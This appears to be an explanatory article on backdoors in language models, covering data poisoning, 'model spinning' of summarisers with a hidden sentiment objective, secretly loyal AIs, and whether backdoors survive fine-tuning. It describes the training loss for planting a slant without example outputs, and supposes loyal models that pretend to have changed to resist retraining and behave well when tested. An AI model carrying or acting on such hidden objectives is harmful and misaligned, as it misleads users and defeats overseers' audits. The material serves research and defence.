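# Backdoor attacks that give a language model a hidden secondary objective, and whether they survive fine-tuning

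## What is a backdoor in a language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to summarise incoming articles. The summaries are accurate and readable, and the editors find nothing odd when they test it. But whenever an article mentions a certain company, the model writes a flattering summary. If the article reports a fire at the company's factory, the summary focuses on how well the company handled it. The pattern is hard to spot because each summary is defensible on its own. The attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in use, because journalists supply the company's name themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built summarisers of this kind and called the technique model spinning.

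Most backdoors in the research literature are cruder and make a model give one fixed response, such as a string of gibberish, when a particular phrase appears. The summariser instead has a second objective alongside its proper job, and this objective affects its summaries of articles that have little else in common. How such an objective gets into a model, and whether it survives further training, depend on how training works.

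### How training shapes a model

A language model is a function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given "The capital of Peru is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Lima". To produce a whole answer, the software around the model repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model calculates the probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights, so changing the weights changes the probabilities. An inspector could not find an instruction such as "praise this company" by reading the weights.

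Training is the search for good weights, and it needs a measure of how bad the current ones are. That measure is the loss. For next-word prediction it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Over a whole text the losses add up:

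L(θ) = − Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and xᵢ for the i-th token. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The small number η is the learning rate. With η at 0.01, a weight of 2.00 whose gradient entry is 3 becomes 1.97. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on fresh batches of text. The step depends only on the examples and the loss, so if a few examples pair a company's name with praise, the same updates that fit the model to the ordinary examples also fit it to those.

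Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. It can then continue any text but is not yet much of an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue with the same kind of loss on a far smaller set of good answers to sample requests. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score any answer. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more probable. The score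 can also come from a source other than human preferences, such as a check of whether a model's software repair works.

### Trigger and payload

Backdoors are older than chatbots and easiest to see in a classifier, a model that outputs a single label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American road signs. They added copies of the training images with a small sticker pasted onto the sign, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled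 the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The sticker is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, which here is to output the wrong label. The method is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to plant a behaviour.

A thought experiment in the same paper helps explain how one network can do both jobs. In it, one network reads signs, a second looks only for the sticker, and a switch selects the attacker's answer when the sticker appears. An attacker normally cannot add a second network, since the user has fixed the design, but training can find weights that make the single network behave like the combination. Gu and his co-authors looked inside some of their sign readers and found groups of artificial neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only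 when the sticker was in the picture.

Text classifiers are just as easy to poison. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) poisoned a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted a trigger, a bland sentence about having seen a film, into some negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. With 1% of the training data poisoned, about a hundred reviews out of 10,000, the backdoor succeeded around 95% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within two percentage points of the clean model's.

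A language model offers a wider choice of payloads. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in which a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if a certain two-word phrase precedes the question. This is still a conventional backdoor, because the triggered output is wrong and anyone who knows the right capital can see that. The slanted summary is harder to detect this way, because its payload is a condition that the output must meet while remaining a usable summary. Its trigger is semantic, meaning that it occurs naturally in the inputs and the attacker need not insert it.

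Adversarial inputs can also make a model misbehave. An attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, until an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker has to find a weakness that already exists, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and can choose any trigger. Gu and his co-authors describe adversarial inputs as exploiting "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial inputs were eliminated, because the purpose of a neural network is to treat inputs with some property differently from others.

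A backdoor also differs from an instruction in the prompt. A company that runs a chatbot can place a line before every conversation asking for praise of its products, and an outsider can hide a similar line in a web page that the chatbot will read, which is known as prompt injection. Somebody with access to the full text that goes into the model can find either instruction, and deleting it ends the effect. A backdoor is in the model's weights, so deleting text from the prompt does not remove it. It also contains no malicious code. Microsoft's account of its research on detecting backdoors distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files, which conventional scanners look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which amounts to a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

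### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can plant a backdoor as early as pretraining, by altering the text the model learns from. The attacker controls only some pages on the public web. The developer chooses the model, the loss, the filtering and every later stage, but cannot read all the trillions of words in the corpus. Vassilev and his co-authors point out that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content of their pages.

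The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor does not seem to grow with the size of the training corpus, at least when the payload is simple. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with a conventional backdoor whose payload was gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, so the result does not show how many documents a subtler aim would need.

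An attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data. Developers buy example answers from contractors and collect comparisons from large numbers of people, any of whom could be working for an attacker. The attacker again controls only some of the examples, but the dataset is much smaller and more carefully prepared. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor at this stage that made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their proportion. They caution that whether attackers could get access to such data in practice is less well studied than web poisoning.

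The third is a finished model that the attacker publishes for others to adapt. This attacker is in a much stronger position because they control everything before release, including the data, the loss, the length of training and even individual weights. Control of the loss matters for hidden objectives because the attacker can then train the desired behaviour without writing out examples of it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) suggests that an attacker could get people to download the model by posing as a mirror site for a well-known model, or by offering a version supposedly specialised for some field. After release, the attacker loses control of training. In the setting studied in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows roughly what the model is for but never sees the developer's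 data, and the developer alone controls the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

### Why more training usually follows

This later training is routine and usually has nothing to do with suspicion of a backdoor. Most organisations can't afford to pretrain a large model, so they start from somebody else's. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes continued pretraining on a code-heavy data mix, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

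Smaller adaptations are far more numerous. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than two million of them by the end of 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users increasingly modify existing models. Alibaba counted over 300,000 models derived from its Qwen family in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site that month, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. The two totals presumably cover different things, and some derivatives are only compressed copies with no further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the site, found that 7% were of models that had been modified at least twice in succession.

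A poisoned base model can pass its backdoor to every model that others build from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps one IBM model with 146 descendants. But when somebody trains a descendant further, the attacker does not control that training, and it may weaken the backdoor. If the backdoor came from the pretraining corpus, this can happen earlier, when the original developer fine-tunes the model. Researchers call the part of a backdoor's effect that remains after later training its persistence. A developer who does not know that a trigger exists is usually not trying to remove the backdoor, so any weakening is a side effect of training for another purpose.

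### Counting successes and false alarms

Measuring a backdoor requires two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears, and the false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. Zhan and colleagues, whose payload is a fixed malicious command, estimate both rates by testing the same 100 inputs with and without the trigger.

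Suppose a model with a fixed-response backdoor produces the payload on 94 of 100 triggered inputs and 2 of 100 clean ones. Its attack success rate is 94% and its false-trigger rate is 2%. If both counts were 94, the trigger would have no effect and the model would just be broken. If the owner then fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean data and the counts fall to 31 and 0, about a third of the original success rate remains, which is still enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

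The false-trigger rate matters to the attacker because payloads that appear without the trigger can expose the backdoor. At 2%, a service that handles 10,000 clean requests a day would misfire about 200 times a day, enough for users to notice and complain. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which studies models that describe what code does, reports success rates above 80% with false-trigger rates below 0.1%. A test on 100 clean inputs could not establish a rate that low, because the true rate could easily be 2 or 3% even if none of them misfired.

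How precisely a backdoor seems to respond to its trigger also depends on the clean inputs used to test it. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, and these mostly did not activate their conventional backdoors. Microsoft's researchers tried fragments of the real trigger, which often did activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough.

Counting is even harder for the summariser that slants its summaries. An unpoisoned model would almost never produce a particular malicious command by chance, so a single appearance is evidence of a backdoor. But an unpoisoned model often writes positive summaries, because the news is sometimes positive. Measuring the slant therefore requires a way to judge tone and a comparison with what an unpoisoned model would have written about the same article.

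## How does a hidden objective differ from a fixed triggered response?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov build the need for a judge of tone into their definition of the attack. They start from an ordinary backdoor, which they describe as two tasks that a single model has learned. The main task t maps normal inputs to normal outputs, such as an article to its summary. The backdoor task t* maps inputs that contain the trigger to outputs that the attacker chose in advance. Nobody can write down a t* of that kind for the slanted summariser, because the attacker doesn't know which articles will come in and has no particular summary in mind. So Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replace the mapping with a test on outputs:

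t*_meta : Y → {0, 1}

Here Y is the set of all possible outputs. The predicate t*_meta gives 1 to an output that meets the attacker's condition, called the meta-task, and 0 to one that doesn't. A meta-backdoor is a backdoor whose payload is to satisfy the meta-task while the model still does its main task.

Ordinary backdoors also fit this definition, but their predicates are trivial. If the payload is the label "speed limit", the predicate is 1 for that label and 0 for everything else, which one line of code can compute. "The summary is positive" cannot be checked so simply, because a sentence like "The plant reopened within a week" is good news for a company but contains no word of praise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use a second model, a sentiment classifier, to compute the predicate. For other meta-tasks, the second model might judge whether the output is toxic or implies a claim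 that the attacker wants readers to believe.

The predicate depends only on the output, so "A superb company" repeated six times would get a 1 whatever the article was about. The main task rules this out because the repeated phrase does not summarize the article. The attacker needs an output that satisfies both the predicate and the main task.

### Why the task must allow many good answers

In an ordinary backdoor, the main task and the attacker's task conflict whenever the trigger is present. A stop sign with a trigger sticker on it is still a stop sign, so the network must misclassify it to deliver the payload. In model spinning, the main task and the attacker's meta-task need not conflict even on triggered inputs, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regard as the crucial difference.

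The condition is easy to state with sets. Write V(x) for the acceptable outputs for an input x, and S for the outputs to which t*_meta gives 1. The attacker has room to work only if

V(x) ∩ S ≠ ∅

for inputs that contain the trigger, meaning that at least one output is both acceptable and to the attacker's liking. An article about a factory fire has a great many acceptable summaries. One might open with the damage and another with the orderly evacuation, and a model that prefers the evacuation has still summarised the article.

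For the classifier that sorts film reviews, V(x) contains only one label. If the review is negative and the attacker wants "positive", the two sets have nothing in common and the model must make a mistake. If the review is positive, an unpoisoned model would have given the attacker's label anyway, so the backdoor changes nothing. Model spinning therefore cannot work on single-label classification. It also cannot work on longer outputs if only one version is right. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels every word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their natural targets are summarisation, translation and open-ended writing. The attacker probably has more room to change the output in some of these tasks than in others, since a summary can leave out a damning sentence but a faithful translation can't.

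A stricter definition of the job also leaves less room for a hidden objective. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require a slanted output to be plausible given the topic and context, but not necessarily true. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one that a person wrote. They acknowledge that it does not measure truthfulness or coherence, so a summary could keep a good score while omitting the most important fact. If an editor requires every report of a fire to mention the injured, V(x) becomes smaller, and some slants that were compatible with the looser job would conflict with the stricter one.

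When the hidden task is compatible with the main task, the evidence of an attack is how often the model produces certain outputs. Suppose an unpoisoned summariser writes positive summaries of 40 out of 100 articles about a company, and a suspect model does so for 65. The difference is large, but any one of the 65 could have come from an unpoisoned model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses a similar statistical definition for the hidden objective it studies. The model must be measurably more likely than the unmodified model to produce outputs that favour a chosen person, but only when a particular condition holds.

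### From a fixed string to a loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes the secret loyalty, a more ambitious objective than a slant on one topic. The model's outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, and nobody discloses this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, might be a state or an executive at an AI company.

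*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* distinguishes activation breadth, the range of conditions under which the behaviour appears, from action breadth, the extent to which the model chooses its actions to suit the context instead of following a fixed specification. A backdoor that outputs gibberish after a certain phrase is at the bottom of both scales. The spun summariser is higher on both because it reacts to any article that names the company and can flatter the company in many ways, but it only slants summaries. A full secret loyalty would be at the top of both scales. Without the attacker specifying either action, the model might slant a policy briefing in one job and leave a security flaw in a program in another.

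The boundary between a hidden objective and a fixed triggered response is blurred. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* lists several forms of loyalty. A model might actively promote the principal's interests, or perform better and ignore its usual constraints when a request appears to come from the principal. It might also just rate the principal too favorably, which is hard to distinguish from a slant on one topic. Lamerton and Roger's models fall in the middle of this range. They encouraged users to act on extreme views, but only when doing so would help one politician. A later test, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, found that a model with a narrow loyalty could come to act on it in more varied ways, though the test used one small model and one principal.

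Universal jailbreak backdoors are hard to classify as either a hidden objective or a fixed triggered response. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who corrupts some of the preference comparisons used to train a model to refuse harmful requests. When the attack worked, adding a secret word to a prompt unlocked harmful answers, including on topics that the poisoned examples had not covered. The trigger is narrow, a single word that somebody has to type. The payload is very broad, but its breadth comes from the user, who supplies the harmful request along with the word, and the model has no aim of its own.

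Rando and Tramèr's backdoor is not a meta-backdoor either, because its payload contradicts the main task. A safety-trained assistant is supposed to refuse harmful requests, so anyone who reads the answer can see that something has gone wrong. The payload is open-ended, and its predicate is complicated enough to qualify, since Rando and Tramèr needed a separate, unpoisoned reward model to score how harmful the answers were.

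Rando and Tramèr also found this breadth difficult to achieve. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer of two answers higher only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 73.3% for an unpoisoned one. But getting the language model to learn the behaviour from that reward took about 5%. When the poison covered only one topic, murder, 3% was enough, but the backdoor generalised poorly to other kinds of harm. When they trained models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, the backdoor did not extend to unseen prompts and topics, so they concluded that reinforcement learning was responsible for the generalisation. That conclusion may be specific to their models and data, because Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

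Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank hidden objectives by sophistication, from systematic political bias through basic backdoors to what they call sophisticated secret loyalties. They consider the bias the least worrying because it has no trigger. It shows up all the time, so evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. High activation breadth therefore doesn't in itself help an attacker. A loyalty that could appear anywhere stays hidden only if the model is selective about when to act on it, and that selectivity is the main reason to think loyalties differ in kind from backdoors.

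### The case for a difference in kind

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies a behaviour and the condition for it, whereas one who plants a loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what would serve it. The model must then represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting is too risky, and pick an action. On a strict definition, a loyalty that needs no password isn't a backdoor, because the attacker has not chosen the conditions under which it appears.

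There may therefore be no fixed trigger to find. Several detection methods try to reverse-engineer the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which Kwon discusses, looks for an output label that a suspiciously small change to the input can produce. Researchers have built backdoors that evade it by varying the trigger from one input to the next, and others that respond to meaning instead of particular words. But Kwon argues that even these connect a condition to a behaviour that the attacker specified during training. For a loyal model, the closest thing to a trigger is the model's own judgment that the moment is right. It might help its principal in one conversation and behave well in a very similar one that looks like a test. Some loyalties could activate only after a password, which would give defenders something to search for, but the model's behaviour afterwards would still be open-ended.

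Defenders have fewer possibilities to search when they look for a secret loyalty, because a trigger could be almost anything but only a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly be the principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mostly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and at 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training is included. These are rough guesses, and they assume an attacker who wants power on a national scale. They leave out companies that want flattering news summaries, for example, and a list of all such companies would be very long. Each candidate also takes more work to check. Testing a suspected trigger takes one run of the model, as Kwon points out, but testing for a loyalty takes many scenarios and some way of telling favouritism from noise.

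Kwon's next difference is that a loyal model would have to consider, potentially on every input, whether it had a chance to help its principal, while an ordinary backdoor involves no such deliberation. If the model decided not to act, its output would be clean, but the deliberation might have left traces in its written reasoning or internal activity. Kwon concedes in a footnote that the distinction is fuzzy, because a model could write out a goal as text and then follow it, which looks like both a learned association and goal-directed reasoning.

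The last of these claims is that a loyalty probably takes more data to instil. A few hundred documents can teach a model to output gibberish after a phrase, but a goal that holds up in unfamiliar situations should be harder to teach, for the same reason that developers find it hard to give models any robust goal. The attacker may also instil the wrong goal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who tries to make a model favour Kim Jong Un and gets one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. The post says there is little evidence that this will hinder attackers and cites Lamerton and Roger's models, which mostly acted only for the chosen politician. However, one variant of their 7-billion-weight model acted for other politicians in 19% of the conversations designed to test for this.

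A loyalty might also behave differently from a fixed response under further training. If an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the developer's training in the last three months could erase it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the attacker would have to make the model resist modification too, for example by pretending to have changed. A fixed response cannot do this, so it lasts only if later updates happen to leave it in place. Whether a model with a planted loyalty would resist in this way is conjecture.

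### What a pretrained model already knows

A reader of Kwon's post disagreed strongly about how much data an attacker would need. The commenter argued that a model would need no extra training to follow a prompt saying it was secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and should act when it saw a certain code phrase. It would already have learned about the party, its aims, and how a secret loyalist behaves. The same would be true of far more obscure organisations, though not of one that doesn't exist. Pretraining text also includes many advertisers, propagandists and employees with agendas of their own, from which a model can learn what covert bias looks like. The commenter therefore expected that an attacker would need fairly little data to link that existing pattern to a cue.

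The commenter's main evidence was work by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization", in which narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in areas that the training never touched. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reprints their abstract. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's, each harmless and not enough to identify him on its own. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Neither change is a backdoor, because neither has a trigger. But the commenter described a version in which the model answered as Hitler only when the user asked it to put its reply in tags.

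Betley and colleagues report another conditional case, which they call an inductive backdoor. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the character in the first film, the opposite of those it was trained on. Both the trigger and the payload came from information about the films that the model had learned before this training.

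In reply, Kwon conceded that the post had been imprecise about what the model must learn. In Kwon's view, a capable model can already identify the principal, but training has to give it a lasting disposition to pursue the principal's interests. Training on examples of unusually helpful advice to the party's supporters might not produce that disposition when the model writes code for an American drone programme. Kwon also thought that imitating a famous person on cue was very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. The commenter saw no obvious difference in complexity between "answer as Hitler if you see this signal" and "answer as an assistant with a secret loyalty if you see this signal", and suggested that the best way to find out was to do the training.

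The one relevant measurement comes from Lamerton and Roger, who trained a fixed-trigger backdoor under the same conditions as their narrow loyalty. The backdoor reached nearly 100% activation in fewer than 1,000 training samples, while the loyalty took much longer. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the payload. This supports Kwon's view of the direction of the effect, but because the loyalty is narrow, the comparison can't show how much data a model would need before it looked for opportunities on its own. The weird generalization experiments support the commenter's point about how much a model can fill in from very few facts, but the model that talks like Hitler does so openly, so it doesn't demonstrate concealment.

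Banerjee and Aarne suggest a way to reconcile the two views. They think a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack could be the same for both. The poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might turn a stronger one into a schemer. If they are right, the difference in kind is real, but the attacker doesn't have to do anything extra to produce it. In 2026 they judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for somebody else, and expected this could change soon. Nobody yet knows whether present methods can produce the broader sort of loyalty, so the claims about deliberation, self-protection and data requirements are predictions about models that nobody has been able to examine.

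### What each difference means for a defender

A meta-backdoor is hard to test for because only the attacker knows the predicate. A test for positive sentiment, for example, will miss a model that slants its summaries towards some factual claim. The non-contradiction condition suggests that defenders can partly address this by giving the model less choice over what to write. If a newspaper asks only for the date, location and number of injured from each report, the model can't slant any of them without making an error that someone can check.

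A trigger search that finds nothing is weak evidence against a loyalty that has no fixed trigger. Kwon proposes looking for systematic favouritism by testing whether a model reasons differently about actions that would benefit a given actor and actions that would harm that actor. This is feasible, at least for high-stakes cases, because the list of candidate principals is short. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests claiming to be each candidate in turn and checking whether the model becomes more willing to do something harmful, but warns that a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass the obvious versions of such tests. Knowing the principal may not be enough, since Lamerton and Roger's audits seldom detected the loyalty even when the auditors had this information.

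According to the same post, a hidden loyalty has a weakness that a fixed response doesn't. A principal's wishes change, so a loyal model may need to recognise the principal's instructions by a password, private knowledge or writing style. A defender who can imitate the principal convincingly could then watch how the model responds. Finding a loyalty this way would not prove that there had been an attack, because the loyalty could have arisen by accident. The post suggests this may have happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which looked up Musk's views before giving an answer.

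If a model with a hidden objective deliberates, defenders have a reason to read its reasoning even when its answers are unobjectionable, and to examine the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take. Kwon calls these methods "somewhat aspirational", and they would reveal nothing before release if the loyalty stayed dormant until the model received a password. If a hidden objective requires more poisoned examples, as predicted, filtering the training data has more chances of catching the attacker, but a defender who relies on this is assuming that the commenter is wrong. Kwon is more confident about a different bottleneck, which is that a loyalty would have to spread to later models to matter in the long run. A model can only spread it by interfering with training data, weights or other parts of the development process, all of which a company can monitor.

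Comparing models from different companies could help detect slants as well as loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a single attacker is unlikely to reach every leading developer, so several models could do the same job and check one another's work. For the newspaper, a second company's summariser would provide the missing estimate of what an unpoisoned model would have written. The two summarisers must not be adapted from the same base model, because if that base were poisoned, both could have the same slant and their summaries would agree.

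## How is a model trained towards an objective when no example outputs exist?

Most attackers plant a backdoor by training the model on examples of the output they want. When Dai and Chen poisoned their film reviews, they only had to change a label. An attacker who wants flattering summaries of every article about some company has to supply such summaries, and in 2021 there was no easy way to get them. If the company is new, there may be no articles to summarise. If there are articles, somebody has to write a positive and plausible summary of each one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), the first version of their work on model spinning, that the attacker can't automate this either, because it would take a model that writes positive summaries on demand, which is what the attacker is trying to build.

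An attacker who trains the model, or who has slipped code into somebody else's training, can add a term to the loss that depends on how a sentiment classifier scores the output. Anyone can download such a classifier, and the attacker never has to write a slanted summary.

### Why the judge's score gives no gradient

An attacker can't train the summariser by having the classifier (the judge) score its written summaries and then taking gradient steps on the score. A gradient step works only if small changes in the weights change the loss. The summariser outputs probabilities, but the judge takes words as input, so the software has to choose each word before the judge can score it, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that choice the same.

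Suppose a summary begins "The fire was" and only three words could come next. The summariser gives "disastrous" a probability of 0.6, "large" 0.3 and "contained" 0.1, and the judge scores them −1, 0 and +1. If the software picks the most probable word, it picks "disastrous" and the score is −1. A small change to one weight might shift the probabilities to 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, but the software would still pick "disastrous" and the score would still be −1. The gradient is therefore zero, and it stays zero until another word becomes more probable than "disastrous", when the score jumps.

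Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by not asking for a gradient through the words. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it for an honest purpose, to make summaries that people prefer. The full reward for a summary y of a post x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this training began. The second term penalizes drift from the original model. If a summary has become ten times as probable, the penalty is 2.3β.

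Reinforcement learning doesn't need example outputs either, so an attacker could use it with a sentiment classifier as the judge. But the judge gives only one score for a whole summary, so the model has to learn by trial and error which words affect it. Training a 6.7-billion-parameter model this way took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days.

### Pseudo-words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept the gradient by putting off the choice of a word. Their method depends on how a language model reads. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per token, and does its calculations on that row. For a definite word, the judge would look up a single row. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead give it an average of all the rows, weighted by the summariser's probabilities. They call the result a pseudo-word, because it is a point in between the real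 words:

pseudo-word = softmax(θ(x)) × W

In this formula, θ(x) is the list of the summariser's raw scores for every possible token, softmax turns those scores into probabilities, and W is the judge's embedding matrix. The judge then processes a string of pseudo-words as if it were ordinary text.

This helps because every small change in the probabilities changes the average slightly, so there is always a gradient to follow. For example, if each row of the matrix held a single number, the word's score, the pseudo-word after "The fire was" would be 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.5. If training shifted the probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it would become +0.1.

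The same toy case shows why the output can stay sensible. If s̄ is the average score, then raising the raw score of word i changes the average at the rate

pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

where pᵢ is the word's probability and sᵢ its own score. At the starting point this comes to −0.30 for "disastrous" and +0.15 for each of the other two words. A step towards positivity therefore makes "disastrous" less likely and the alternatives more likely. Now add a fourth word, "delicious", with a score of +1 and a probability of 0.001. Its rate is only about 0.0015, so at first it hardly moves. The words that gain most are ones the summariser already considered plausible. Over many steps, though, small pushes in the same direction add up, and an unlikely word can become common.

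The real judge's rows are hundreds of numbers long, and it computes the sentiment from the whole sequence, so "not disastrous" can score differently from "disastrous". The gradient passes back through the judge to the summariser, but the judge is frozen, so only the summariser's weights change. If the judge's weights could change too, training might just make it rate everything as positive.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) used the averaging trick before the attack existed, in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, to control the sentiment and tense of short sentences. They called the average a "soft" word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then made the training signal depend on a trigger. Researchers still use such gradients for harmless purposes. For example, *∇-Reasoner* (2026) sends the gradient from a reward model back through softened tokens to improve an answer while the model is generating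 it.

The drawback of this trick is that training uses pseudo-words, but the software must pick real words once the model is in use. *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) describes this mismatch and warns that pseudo-words tend to introduce artefacts and become a poorer approximation as the vocabulary grows. In the toy case, training could move the probabilities to 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, which would improve the average from −0.5 to −0.05 but leave "disastrous" as the most probable word.

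### A loss with four parts

The summariser also has to learn when to apply the slant, so it needs training articles with and without the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov copied each article and its summary, then replaced the same name in both copies with the trigger. The copied summaries are otherwise identical to the originals, so they are not slanted.

Write x for an ordinary article and y for its summary, and x* and ỹ for the copies that contain the trigger. Let z be the label the attacker wants from the judge, such as "positive", and z̄ the opposite label. The loss is then

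ℓ = αL_main(x, y) + (1 − α)L_meta(x*, z) + (1/c)[αL_main(x*, ỹ) + (1 − α)L_meta(x, z̄)]

L_main is the usual next-word loss. L_meta applies the same formula to the probability that the judge gives to the label.

- αL_main(x, y) trains the model to summarise ordinary articles well.
- (1 − α)L_meta(x*, z) trains it to produce positive output when the trigger is present.
- αL_main(x*, ỹ) trains it to keep summarising properly when the trigger is present.
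- (1 − α)L_meta(x, z̄) discourages positive output when the trigger is absent.

The number α sets the balance between summarising and slanting. Dividing the compensating terms, shown in square brackets, by c makes them weaker. On an article about a fatal fire, L_meta(x*, z) rewards a cheerful summary while L_main(x*, ỹ) rewards the original grim one, so a spun summary is a compromise between the two.

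### What happens without the compensating terms

To show what the compensating terms do, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used ROUGE, a word-overlap score, to measure whether an output was still a summary. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced several versions of the score, including ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. Suppose the human summary is "A lion escaped from the park" and the model writes "A lion fled the park". They share four words, which is four-fifths of the model's words and two-thirds of the human's. The harmonic mean of those fractions is 0.73, which researchers would report as 73. Real scores are much lower, and an unpoisoned summariser in these experiments scored 41.7.

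The other measure was meta-task accuracy, the share of outputs that the judge classified as satisfying the attacker's condition. The unpoisoned summariser scored 41.2% when that condition was positive sentiment.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then removed the compensating terms and tried several balances between the two remaining terms. Triggered outputs always reached at least 99.5% on the meta-task, but their ROUGE-1 score fell below 2, and in some runs to 0.0. A score of zero means that the output shares no words with the human summary, not even "the" or "a". The model had learned to score well on the meta-task without summarising the article. On articles without the trigger, ROUGE-1 stayed at about 41.6 and meta-task accuracy at about 41%, both practically normal. An owner who tested only ordinary articles would therefore not have noticed that the trigger made the model produce nonsense.

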